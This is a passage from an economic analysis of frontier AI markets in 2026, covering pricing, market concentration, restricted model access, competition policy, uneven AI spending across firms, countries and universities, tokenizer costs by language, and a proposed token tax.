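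A third company would find it very expensive to join them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most specialised model developers have annual revenue of less than $1 billion, and $1 billion would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

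Access to investors adds to the advantage. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in November, raising $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, so the sale could pay for two.

The most likely new rivals are therefore companies that are already rich. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in 2023, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Most of the world's AI computing power doesn't go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains, so the hardware for another attempt probably exists. But its supply is concentrated in a few companies. The OECD cites estimates that three cloud companies had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for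 graphics processors, the main chips for AI.

### Large markups and small profits

The table compares the two leading companies. It draws on The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), and Epoch AI's figures on computing.

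| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | $1.0 billion profit | $12.3 billion loss |
| Yearly rate of revenue, July or August | $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Yearly growth in computing costs | 4-fold | 3-fold |

An estimate cited by You and Bye put the whole generative AI industry at $175 billion a year in June. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion would be 60% of that, but that figure is more recent, so their true share was probably lower. Anthropic also counts the full price customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had 69% of spending on generative AI models, according to the estimate Korinek and Vipra used. The market may be no more concentrated now than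 it was then, and the leader has changed.

Anthropic's prices are far above the cost of serving its customers. In the first half of 2026, it collected about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving tokens, up from less than $1.20 a year earlier. If the same ratio applied to Claude Fable 5.2, the $24 example job would cost Anthropic about $3.50 to run. The ratio is an average across all its models, and it would be lower if it included serving costs that the company may book elsewhere, such as those of free accounts. Even so, Bertrand competition no longer describes these prices well.

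The markup hasn't made Anthropic very profitable. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation scheme. Without those charges and pay in shares, the company made a 15% margin, down from 19% in the second quarter. The markup mostly paid for research and new computing. If competition forced the price down to the cost of serving a customer, no developer could recover the cost of training the next model.

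Buyers can still push prices down. Lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, a modest effect at about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cut prices on two of its newest models after business customers moved work to cheaper Chinese ones. Competition from open-weight models therefore holds down the prices of closed models, even for people who never use open-weight ones.

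Some observers expect prices to rise once AI companies have shareholders to satisfy. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* compares them with Uber, whose investors subsidized rides until it had enough customers to charge more. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that model companies would go public and then raise prices "because they have to."

The comparison fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI pays to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT free, and its second-quarter loss was almost twice its revenue. Anthropic seems to earn far more from tokens than it spends serving them, so it has less need to raise prices. It priced Claude Fable 5.2 a fifth below Fable 5 in the same season that it sold its shares. This is only one case, and OpenAI hasn't gone public yet.

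Anthropic's long-term contracts could push prices up or down, depending on demand. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and must pay much of that even if customers buy little. If demand is weak, it will gain from selling time at low prices on machines it has already paid for and would otherwise leave idle, but if demand exceeds capacity, it has little reason to discount.

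### How easily customers leave

A seller can keep its prices high only if its customers find it hard to leave. Customers who pay by use provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and many of its contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, which was less than three months' revenue at the second quarter's rate.

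Customers have also used this freedom. Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by July, overtaking OpenAI, which had started well ahead. Its growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, businesses respond within months when one company's models fall behind.

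They don't all respond, however. In July, about 19% of Anthropic spending by customers of the expense-card company Ramp went to versions of Opus and Sonnet that Anthropic had already replaced, according to Ramp billing data quoted by Willison. Some of those buyers may have preferred the old model, but others probably hadn't had time to test a new one. Fable 5, the most expensive model, accounted for only 8% of the spending, against 28% for Opus 4.8. Willison thinks Fable 5's price put buyers off, which would limit how much Anthropic can charge for its best model.

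Many customers are nevertheless willing to pay more for Anthropic's models. In August, the company had 65% of spending but only 30% of tokens on a service that the software firm Vercel runs for reaching many models, according to The State of AI. Customers there paid about 4.3 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's:

(65 / 30) / (35 / 70) = 4.3

This could reflect better models or a reluctance to switch. Vercel's service makes it easy to change models, so better models are the more likely explanation among its customers, though perhaps not among companies with long contracts.

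Such contracts are becoming more common. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. These deals help large firms that can predict their use, but they make it harder for a new seller to win those firms' business.

The ties between model companies and cloud companies have loosened in one respect. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and in April it was the only frontier model on sale through all three of the largest cloud services, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. A bank that uses Microsoft's cloud can therefore buy from Anthropic without switching. But much of Anthropic's computing power comes from customers who also compete with it, according to a Register article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).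 Those companies could favour their own models when computing power is scarce, though doing so would risk some of the $390 billion or more that Anthropic has promised to four of them.

### How a supplier with market power would charge

Minimum-spend contracts matter to small firms for another reason. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys its AI from a single foreign seller. The seller can charge a fee per unit of use, such as a token, and an access fee that every firm pays regardless of size.

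A usage fee raises the cost of each product, and firms pass it on to their customers. An access fee raises the cost of being in business at all. In the model, firms enter an industry until the average firm just covers its fixed costs, so the number of firms is

number of firms = industry sales / (*σ* × (other fixed costs + access fee))

Here *σ* measures how readily customers switch between firms. If *σ* is 5, each firm has a fifth of its sales left to cover fixed costs. In a hypothetical industry with annual sales of $50 million, each firm has fixed costs of $100,000 before any access fee. Each firm then needs $500,000 in sales to survive, so the industry has room for 100 firms. An access fee of $100,000 would be minor for a large firm, but here it doubles the sales each firm needs to $1 million, and 50 firms disappear.

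Frontier models don't carry a fixed access fee today, since anyone can buy a few cents' worth of tokens. If suppliers offered good prices only to customers who made large commitments, that would be closer to an access fee, and small firms would be at a disadvantage even if the list price kept falling.

Athey and Scott Morton also examine the effect on incomes. Workers whom AI displaces compete for jobs in other industries, which lowers wages there. Normally the savings from AI would partly compensate them by making some products cheaper. But an AI seller with market power can keep those savings, and if the seller is foreign, the money also leaves the country. Displaced workers then lose from cheap AI and can lose again when its price rises, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". This theoretical result depends on the seller facing no serious competition. In 2026, two leaders keep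 overtaking each other and open-weight models are a few months behind, so the result applies more to a possible future monopoly than to the current market.

### Access that money doesn't buy

Refusal of access is a more immediate concern than price-setting because sellers and governments have already refused it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but supplied it only to selected organisations. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a restricted preview to trusted partners and other chosen organisations, then released it more widely, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Korinek and Vipra point out that access was already selective with GPT-4, which Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley had before their competitors did.

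Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the risk it posed to computer security. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Giving the makers of widely used software access first lets them fix weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. Other businesses benefit too, since a small shop is safer when its operating system and payment software are secure.

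The companies left out are still at a disadvantage. The OECD cites the release as a case where partnerships with established companies can bring "an undue competitive advantage", and lists cloud services, cybersecurity and finance among the industries where this could happen. A large security company with Mythos in April could offer its clients a kind of inspection that a two-person rival couldn't match however much it spent. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, about two months later. That delay may not matter to most businesses, but it gives a company with early access enough time to win a contract that lasts for years.

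The safety benefit of restricting access also shrinks over time. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, so a restriction of a few months can give defenders most of the available head start. If the restriction lasts much longer, it protects them less and less because attackers can download a comparable model, while the excluded firms continue to lose business.

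Customers can lose access even to a publicly released model. Fable 5 went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls, according to Axios. Such controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but this time American customers lost the model too. It had come out only on June 9, so few businesses can have depended on it yet. A similar order a year after release could stop work at thousands of firms. The OECD warns that countries without their own AI industry are exposed to service disruptions, export controls and a foreign seller's pricing power.

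A customer can prepare for losing access to a model by keeping a second supplier's model ready. A tested backup costs $4,800, based on the earlier estimate for a week of tuning. That would add about half a percent to the bill of a firm that spends $1 million a year on tokens, but nearly double the bill of one that spends $5,000. Small firms are therefore the most likely to have no backup when a model becomes unavailable.

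The same difficulty arises when a company permanently retires a model, because customers who are happy with it have to test a replacement on the seller's timetable. This affects many of the customers behind the 19% of spending on Anthropic models that still went to replaced versions in July.

Shortages of computing power limit access in a milder way. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. A seller that runs short can raise prices, cap each customer's use, or give priority to its biggest customers. Caps annoy heavy users but may be the fairest option for people with little money, who would be the first to drop out if prices rose.

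Anthropic also covered part of its computing shortage by renting $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its total computing costs. It paid much higher prices than it does under long contracts, so its profit margin fell. The company absorbed much of the extra cost that quarter instead of passing it on to customers. It could do so because it had well over $100 billion available, and a smaller seller might have had to turn customers away.

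### What competition authorities can do

By late 2024, authorities had mostly investigated and published principles. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 into the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union was examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and the US Justice Department was looking into Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that helps customers use chips more efficiently. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published principles that included access to data and computing power, fair dealing, and the ability to combine different companies' products. In July 2024, the American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement of concern. None of these steps set a price or required a company to serve anyone, so they provide little evidence about what would work.

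Many economists think authorities waited too long to act on online platforms, and the case for acting early on AI rests on that experience. The OECD warns that early rules may slow innovation, while late ones may come after a few companies have secured their position. It recommends watching the market closely, helping smaller firms get data, computing power and skills, and scrutinising acquisitions and partnerships.

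A company can in effect remove a competitor without buying it, so authorities have reason to review partnerships as well as mergers. Microsoft did this in March 2024, when it hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra would give authorities stronger powers to stop deals in advance, because a company can transfer valuable technology before a court undoes a merger. They admit that it is hard to tell which small companies would have become serious competitors.

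Their proposal to make companies share data looks weaker. It could conflict with privacy law, and by their own account user data improve models only modestly. Common technical standards, which would let a program switch from one model to another without changes, are cheaper and less controversial. Many buyers already switch quickly, so standards would mainly help firms that lack the staff to rewrite and retest their software, and wouldn't help a firm committed by contract to three years of minimum spending.

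Korinek and Vipra's most relevant proposal for excluded firms is a rule against discrimination. American law forbids electricity companies to give similar customers unreasonably different prices or service. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to treat competing customers alike and to give other companies' products the same access as its own. A strict version would also have forced Anthropic to sell Mythos to everyone or to no one. A more workable version would let the developer set security conditions but require it to publish them and accept any customer who meets them. A two-person security firm could then apply on the same terms as a bank, though it might still struggle to afford the safeguards.

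Korinek and Vipra accept that safety should come first if models become dangerous enough. Publishing weights and research helps competitors catch up, but it also helps people who would misuse the models. Stronger competition can tempt developers to spend less time on safety testing. A government that wants both competition and safety may therefore have to supervise a few large developers closely instead of trying to increase their number.

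Price regulation is the most direct remedy and probably the hardest to get right. Athey and Scott Morton show that if a government caps only the usage fee or only the access fee, a monopolist can recover the money through the other. Low token prices with a large compulsory subscription would suit big firms and drive out small ones. They conclude that a government would need to regulate both fees and help displaced workers into other jobs. A price cap would also have to allow for research costs. A cap set at the cost of serving customers would have removed about 85% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and with it most of the money for new models.

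## Who buys frontier models now: firms, individuals, universities and countries

A small number of firms buy most of the AI that businesses pay for. In October 2026, the median firm among customers of the expense-card company Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than the price of one $20 subscription. A typical firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee, 625 times as much. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, adds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. We would expect spending this uneven if expensive models concentrate AI capability, but it could also arise if most firms had little use for frontier models.

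### The heaviest spenders

Ramp's index adds up the card and bill payments that more than 70,000 American firms make to AI companies. It leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. The median firm therefore probably uses more AI than the $16 figure suggests. The table compares the October figures with the June figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

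| Monthly AI spending per employee | June report | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firm in the top 1% | $7,449 | $10,200 | 37% |
| Typical firm in the top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

The gap in dollars grew by about $2,750 per employee, but the ratio between the top and the middle fell slightly, from 655 to 625. This is some evidence that the lead does not keep compounding, though it covers only a few months. The top figure is also unstable because it is based on few firms. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, it fell 9.7% in August, and late transactions had raised the July estimate from about $7,400 to $8,000.

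The firms at the top are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so many are likely to be young and some quite small. Start-ups with generous investors don't fit Jasani's picture of start-ups that can't afford to experiment, though those living on their founders' savings are in a very different position. Spending per employee can be misleading. A ten-person company that sells an AI legal assistant to thousands of lawyers buys tokens for all of them, so its spending per employee is very high even if its own staff use little AI.

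In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service had risen to 13.3%, from 0.8% in June, but Kharazian expects those teams to prefer cheaper and faster models. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found a similar divide between industries, and expects professional and business services to spend $3,470 per employee on AI in 2026, compared with nearly $900 for manufacturers. It also reports a 14-fold gap between leading adopters and the median firm, while Ramp reports a 625-fold gap. The two aren't directly comparable, since Ramp's top group is the top 1% of firms and Ramp counts only payments to a fairly narrow set of AI companies.

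### Frontier AI and everyday AI

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) argued in June that businesses were splitting into two groups, as high prices pushed scarce computing power towards the uses that earn the most from it. It expects agents that need a lot of inference to end up in a narrower set of firms that have the money to pay for them, the research skill to use them and hard problems that are profitable to solve. For the rest of the economy, it considers simpler models that help employees search, draft and check a better buy until chips and power become less scarce. Having enough money is only one of the three conditions for using the agents, so the argument also gives some support to the barriers view.

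Its main evidence is a fall in an index of spending on language models, which can happen because sellers cut prices or because buyers switch to cheaper models. Only the second would indicate a split. Ramp's data separate the two better. The average price its customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45%. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Fortune that companies were choosing mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet as the default for all staff (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*).

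Frontier models still took 67.7% of spending in September and 69.5% in October. If they had 45% of the tokens in September, each of their tokens cost about two and a half times as much as one from another model:

(67.7 / 45) / (32.3 / 55) = 2.6

The market has split, but the expensive part isn't shrinking. Few of the firms that economise seem to use open-weight models to do so. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp pay for the routing platforms that offer these models, and some of them use the platforms for closed models. This figure doesn't capture firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, as Stripe does.

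### Uber's budget

To encourage its staff to use AI coding tools, Uber ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that the company then spent its whole 2026 budget for those tools in four months. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) puts the cost at $500 to $2,000 a month for each of 5,000 engineers. At those rates, four months would cost $10 million to $40 million.

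Three months of the tools would cost between 0.8% and 3.2% of the $951 million Uber spent on research and development in the first quarter. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, considers the overrun unsurprising because Uber set the budget in 2025, before anyone knew how popular coding agents would become. The episode is better evidence that these bills are hard to predict than that Uber cannot afford them.

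Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool. Willison calculates that an engineer who uses two tools can spend up to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay of an Uber software engineer in the United States. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that by August, Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using frontier tools and lowered its cost per token. It made better use of stored text, changed the default model and let engineers see what they were spending. Its chief technology officer didn't say whether total use had risen or fallen. In general, cheaper tokens have led to larger bills. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved in a year while companies' use grew by 450%, which would make the average bill 2.75 times as large (0.5 × 5.5).

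A smaller company could copy all of Uber's measures, but each would cost more per engineer. A week of an engineer's time costs $4,800, which is less than a dollar for each of Uber's 5,000 engineers but $480 each at a firm with ten. Uber could also get its budget badly wrong for four months and then fix it, and Jasani thinks this is the advantage large companies have.

### Why small firms buy less

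Estimates of the share of firms that use any AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine tenths. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 19.8% of American firms in early May. Ramp's figure for October is 56.8% of its own customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation used AI regularly, but that 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of the three surveys, only the Census Bureau's was designed to represent all American businesses.

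It found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Use differed more by industry than by size, with 39.7% of information companies using AI compared with around 14% of retailers. The St. Louis Fed also concluded from Ramp's data that industry matters much more than size.

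Size still makes a difference within an industry. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Census Bureau's more detailed questions, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. But part of the gap between large and small firms would exist even if money made no difference, because a firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. The Census Bureau asks about 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources. If each function in any firm had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a large firm with all 15 functions would have a 54% chance of counting as a user (1 − 0.95¹⁵), and a small firm with four would have a 19% chance. The 5% is invented, but the results are close to the real figures for large and small firms.

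In surveys, the most common reason firms give for not using AI is that it doesn't suit their work, rather than its price. The North Carolina Department of Commerce found that 63% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI considered it not applicable to their work. JBizNews puts the figure at nearly 82% for American firms with fewer than five employees, presumably counting only those that don't use AI. The OECD also found that this was the most common barrier to generative AI for small and medium-sized firms. A JPMorganChase study of bank data found that newer small businesses were more likely to start paying for AI early and increased their use faster. Since new businesses rarely have the most money, habit may affect adoption more than budget does.

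These answers need some caution, because an owner who has never watched an agent work may not know what it could do, and whether AI is "applicable" depends partly on its price. A program that sorts repair emails is worth 30 cents a run to a small landlord, but perhaps not $24. In an OECD (2026) survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, lack of time, maintenance costs and skills gaps also held back the use of digital tools. The sample isn't representative, and 61% of the firms already used some AI, but 76% of those users relied on simple tools for isolated tasks, according to EntNerd's *OECD Study*.

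The surveys also ask about AI of any kind, including free chatbots, so they can't show whether price keeps firms from the best models. Buying patterns suggest that it often does. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* says take-up of the expensive Claude Fable 5 was slower than expected, and even Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct licences for Anthropic's coding tool. Kharazian's explanation is that businesses will pay high prices, but the mid-priced alternatives "are also really good." Most small firms, then, seem to buy AI based on whether it is useful, and price seems to have more effect on which model they choose. Some firms probably know they need the best model and can't afford it, but they would be hard to find in these data.

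### Free users, subscribers and the $200 plan

OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, according to Axios, so about one user in 18 pays. Axios says the people who run coding agents are a small fraction even of the subscribers.

The table compares subscription prices of $20 and $200 a month with average national income per person in 2024, to show how affordable a single global price is in different countries. The income figures are rounded from World Bank data.

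| Country | Income per person | $20 a month, as a share of income | $200 a month, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $84,000 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Brazil | $10,000 | 2.4% | 24% |
| Uganda | $1,000 | 24% | 240% |

The essay *Artificial Intelligence for the few* compares subscription prices with average incomes worldwide. It applies a United Nations target for basic broadband, which counts as affordable if it costs no more than 2% of average income. By that standard, the $20-a-month plan is affordable where average income is at least $12,000 a year ($240 / 0.02), and the $200 plan where it is at least $120,000. The essay finds no country with an average income that high. It estimates that, by the same rule, only the top fifth of earners in the United States could afford the $200 plan, and the bottom tenth couldn't afford either plan.

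The essay exaggerates when it says that only a handful of rich countries pass the test for the $20 plan. The World Bank classes more than 80 economies as high-income, a category that starts at about $14,000 per person, and all of them would pass. A rule for basic broadband is also a strict standard for a premium product, and the essay ignores the free version when it counts anyone who can't afford a plan as having no access. But a programmer in Kampala on an average income would still need more than two years' pay for each year of the $200 plan, and would have to borrow the money even if they expected to earn it back.

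For people who can afford them, subscriptions are a bargain. Willison estimated in June that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and paid each company $100. Large companies can no longer buy those plans, so a freelancer may pay a tenth of what Uber pays for the same tokens. That advantage lasts only as long as AI companies keep subsidising heavy users. Mid-sized companies could get the worst deal if they are too big for an individual plan and too small to negotiate a discount.

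Price can't be the main reason for differences in the use of free services. The OECD (2026) found a gap in AI use of about 21 percentage points between people with high and low incomes, and a similar gap by education. The gap between age groups was 53.6 points, even though the free version costs the same at any age. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that half of US adults used generative AI outside work by November 2025, and 41% of workers used it at work.

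Free use also has value. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that Americans' annual consumer surplus from generative AI (the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay) reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. The value to the median user tripled over the year, so the gain didn't go only to a few enthusiasts. But people with more money are willing to pay more for the same thing, so the measure is a poor guide to how evenly the benefits are spread.

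### What a university researcher can run

Ramp and the Census Bureau track businesses, so university spending is harder to see, but current prices give some idea of what a researcher can afford. A doctoral student comparing two ways of instructing an agent on 200 tasks, with five runs per task under each method, would need 2,000 runs. On Artificial Analysis's index, a task costs an average of $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2 and about 94 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol.

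| Design of the study | Runs | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods, 200 tasks, five runs each | 2,000 | $53,080 | $1,880 |
| Two methods, 200 tasks, one run each | 400 | $10,616 | $376 |
| Two methods, 40 tasks, five runs each | 400 | $10,616 | $376 |

A company laboratory could pay $53,000 for such an experiment without much discussion. At a university, it could take most of one student's research budget for the year. The student could save money by running each task once, but agents' results and costs vary from run to run, so a small difference between the methods might be chance. Using fewer tasks would also make the estimate less certain. The student could instead switch to the cheaper model, but then might not know whether the result holds for the model that companies use for their hardest work.

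Cost therefore pushes researchers towards short tasks and cheap models. They can still study many questions well this way, such as whether a model treats two groups of job applicants differently, because each run needs only a page or two of text. Questions about what agents do over days of work are the hardest to study this way. The 19-day run in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test cost $2,600, so ten runs of the same setup would cost $26,000, and testing any variation would add to that.

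Scientists need a model's weights to study the calculations inside it, so they can't do this research on closed models, whatever their budget. Universities without a server big enough for the largest open-weight models have to study smaller ones or find an industry partner, and a partner with a commercial interest may have some say over what gets studied.

### Countries that host the chips and countries that rent them

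AI use closely tracks national income. The World Bank's figures on ChatGPT visits, described earlier, show that use among internet users is nearly 50 times as high in rich countries as in poor ones. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was about a quarter of its share. Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as India per working-age person. Each comparison covers only one company's product, and neither separates the effect of price from the effects of language, electricity or skills.

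Countries also differ in the AI chips they host. In 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute mapped where the largest cloud companies keep these chips. They call countries with chips powerful enough to train advanced models the "Compute North", and countries with chips better suited to running models that someone else has trained the "Compute South". Most other countries host neither and are in the "Compute Desert". *Artificial Intelligence for the few* and *Position*, the paper on token taxes, use a simpler version in which the Compute South is every country that has to rent from the North.

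Renting needn't cost more, since a developer in Dakar pays the same list price as one in Zurich. Where a model is hosted affects control more than price. A government can regulate, tax or inspect a data centre on its own territory, but it has little influence over one abroad. A foreign government can also cut off the supply, as American export controls briefly did in June. A country with its own data centre still needs a model to run on it. *Position* lists France's Mistral and the United Arab Emirates' G42 as the main developers outside the United States and China, and calls them second-rate. A Compute South country could run Kimi or Ergo on its own machines and keep the service going in a dispute, though the model would be a few months behind the frontier.

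### Why some languages cost more

At the same price per token, text costs more in some languages than in others. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer from a large sample of writing, starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur most often. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens. A word in a language that is rare in the sample stays in several pieces, and the user pays for each one. In some scripts, a single letter can take more than one token.

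Tokenizers can make some languages much more expensive to use than English, but developers can reduce the gap. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages. With the previous tokenizer, the greeting took 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati. With the new one, it took 24 in English and 33 in Gujarati. By changing how it divided the text, OpenAI cut the extra cost of Gujarati over English from 437% to 38%.

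The $24 example job would cost $33 at the newer ratio if all of its text were in Gujarati, and about $129 at the older one. These ratios may not apply to today's models, because one greeting is a very small sample, GPT-4o is long out of date, and each company's tokenizer divides text differently. An agent's instructions, code and tool results are also often in English, which makes the difference smaller in practice. Models can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long contract in a language that needs more tokens may not fit when its English translation would.

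Many of these languages are spoken in poorer countries, so their speakers can pay more despite having lower incomes. Those who know English can partly avoid the higher price by writing to the model in English.

### Free services, shared machines and joint purchasing

Free tiers already reach far more people than any government programme, and ChatGPT's reaches about 850 million. They can spread cheap models but not frontier agents. If each of those 850 million people ran one $24 example job a month on Claude Fable 5.2, the list price would total $245 billion a year, more than the $175 billion that the whole generative AI industry was earning at midyear. The same jobs would cost about $3 billion a year on GPT-6 Luna.

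A government could pay for access instead. Giving a million Ugandans, or one person in 50, a $20-a-month plan would cost $240 million a year, about half a percent of national income. Many Ugandans lack reliable electricity or a cheap data connection, and the money would probably do more good spent on those. Subsidies make more sense for people who have the skills and the connection but can't afford a plan, such as university researchers.

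Public computing means that a government buys machines, or time on them, and shares them among users. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot for researchers, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Sharing keeps the machines busy. In the earlier example, machines for a large open-weight model cost $235,000 a year, which would buy about 9,800 example jobs on Claude Fable 5.2. If 50 laboratories shared the machines and ran 500 jobs a day between them, they would get about 182,500 jobs a year, though on a weaker model. A public programme could usefully offer shared machines for most work and credits for experiments that need a closed frontier model.

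Public machines also have to be replaced. Axios compares today's divide with electricity in 1930, when nearly 90% of American city homes had power but only about 10% of farms did. Private companies found it unprofitable to wire scattered farms, and federal loans eventually paid for the lines. Power lines last for decades, so farmers could repay the loans over years of use. But chips become obsolete in a few years and users have to buy tokens every month, so an AI programme needs a permanent budget.

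Watkins advises mid-sized organisations, such as regional hospital groups, to form purchasing consortia if frontier models stay well ahead of open-weight ones. These would need no public money. Together, members could promise enough spending to get the discounts that suppliers offer large firms, and they could share the cost of testing each new model. But a consortium would have to commit to a minimum spend, which its members might regret if prices kept falling.

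### A tax on tokens

*Position*, published in March 2026, proposes a surcharge on model use that AI companies would pay to the government of the customer's country. At 10%, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills for tokens. The paper mainly argues that AI could replace workers and so reduce the income taxes that governments rely on. Taxing models where people use them, instead of where they run, would give Compute South countries a share of the revenue. These countries would get little from a tax on data centres or company profits, since AI companies can keep both elsewhere.

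To collect the tax, a government has to know how many tokens a company sold. The company has a reason to report too few, and outsiders can't see the hidden reasoning that makes up much of the text. The paper would make cloud companies check the count in up to three steps:

1. The cloud company estimates the tokens from its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard rate based on average use of that type of model.
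3. If that fails too, the AI company has to open its system to an auditor.

The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably. For now, a government would therefore need the third, which AI companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

The exemptions are a bigger weakness. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a business that uses a model to make something else wouldn't pay. Consumption taxes normally work this way to avoid taxing the same product twice. But the exemption would cover most of the spending described above, including spending by the 1% of firms that bring in 80% of business revenue. A company that replaced half its staff with agents might owe nothing, while a student with a $20 plan would pay $22 if the seller passed on the tax. The proposal is also inconsistent on this point, because the paper elsewhere discusses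 companies that use AI in place of workers as if they would be taxed.

Taxing business use as well would create another problem. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't buy tokens, and by the paper's own account there is no good way to tax such firms. The paper suggests an international register of advanced chips. Until one existed, large companies with steady demand could avoid the tax by buying machines, while small companies that have to rent would still pay it.

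A token tax also doesn't widen access by itself. The paper warns that higher prices could push out people who can barely afford to pay, worsening the digital divide. Free-tier users aren't billed, so they presumably wouldn't be taxed, which would protect many of the poorest users. The effect on everyone else depends on how the government spends the money. A 10% tax on subscriptions could fund one free subscription for every ten sold, which would help little in a country where few people subscribe. Speakers of languages that need more tokens would pay more tax on the same text, so the paper proposes separate rates for different languages.

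A small country might not be free to introduce the tax. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies, and the paper predicts similar pressure over AI. It recommends that countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law. It also proposes exempting smaller AI companies and delaying the tax until AI causes very rapid economic growth, to avoid slowing adoption before then. Because of that delay, the tax wouldn't help with the differences in access that exist now.

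## Whether a stronger model brings better results and higher earnings

Unequal access to frontier models widens income gaps only if stronger models raise their users' earnings. In ordinary work, the few studies that compare models find modest or undetectable gains from a newer one. In the two main bargaining experiments, weaker agents got their users prices that were 1% to 14% worse. Most research instead compares people who have AI with people who don't.

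### Production and contests

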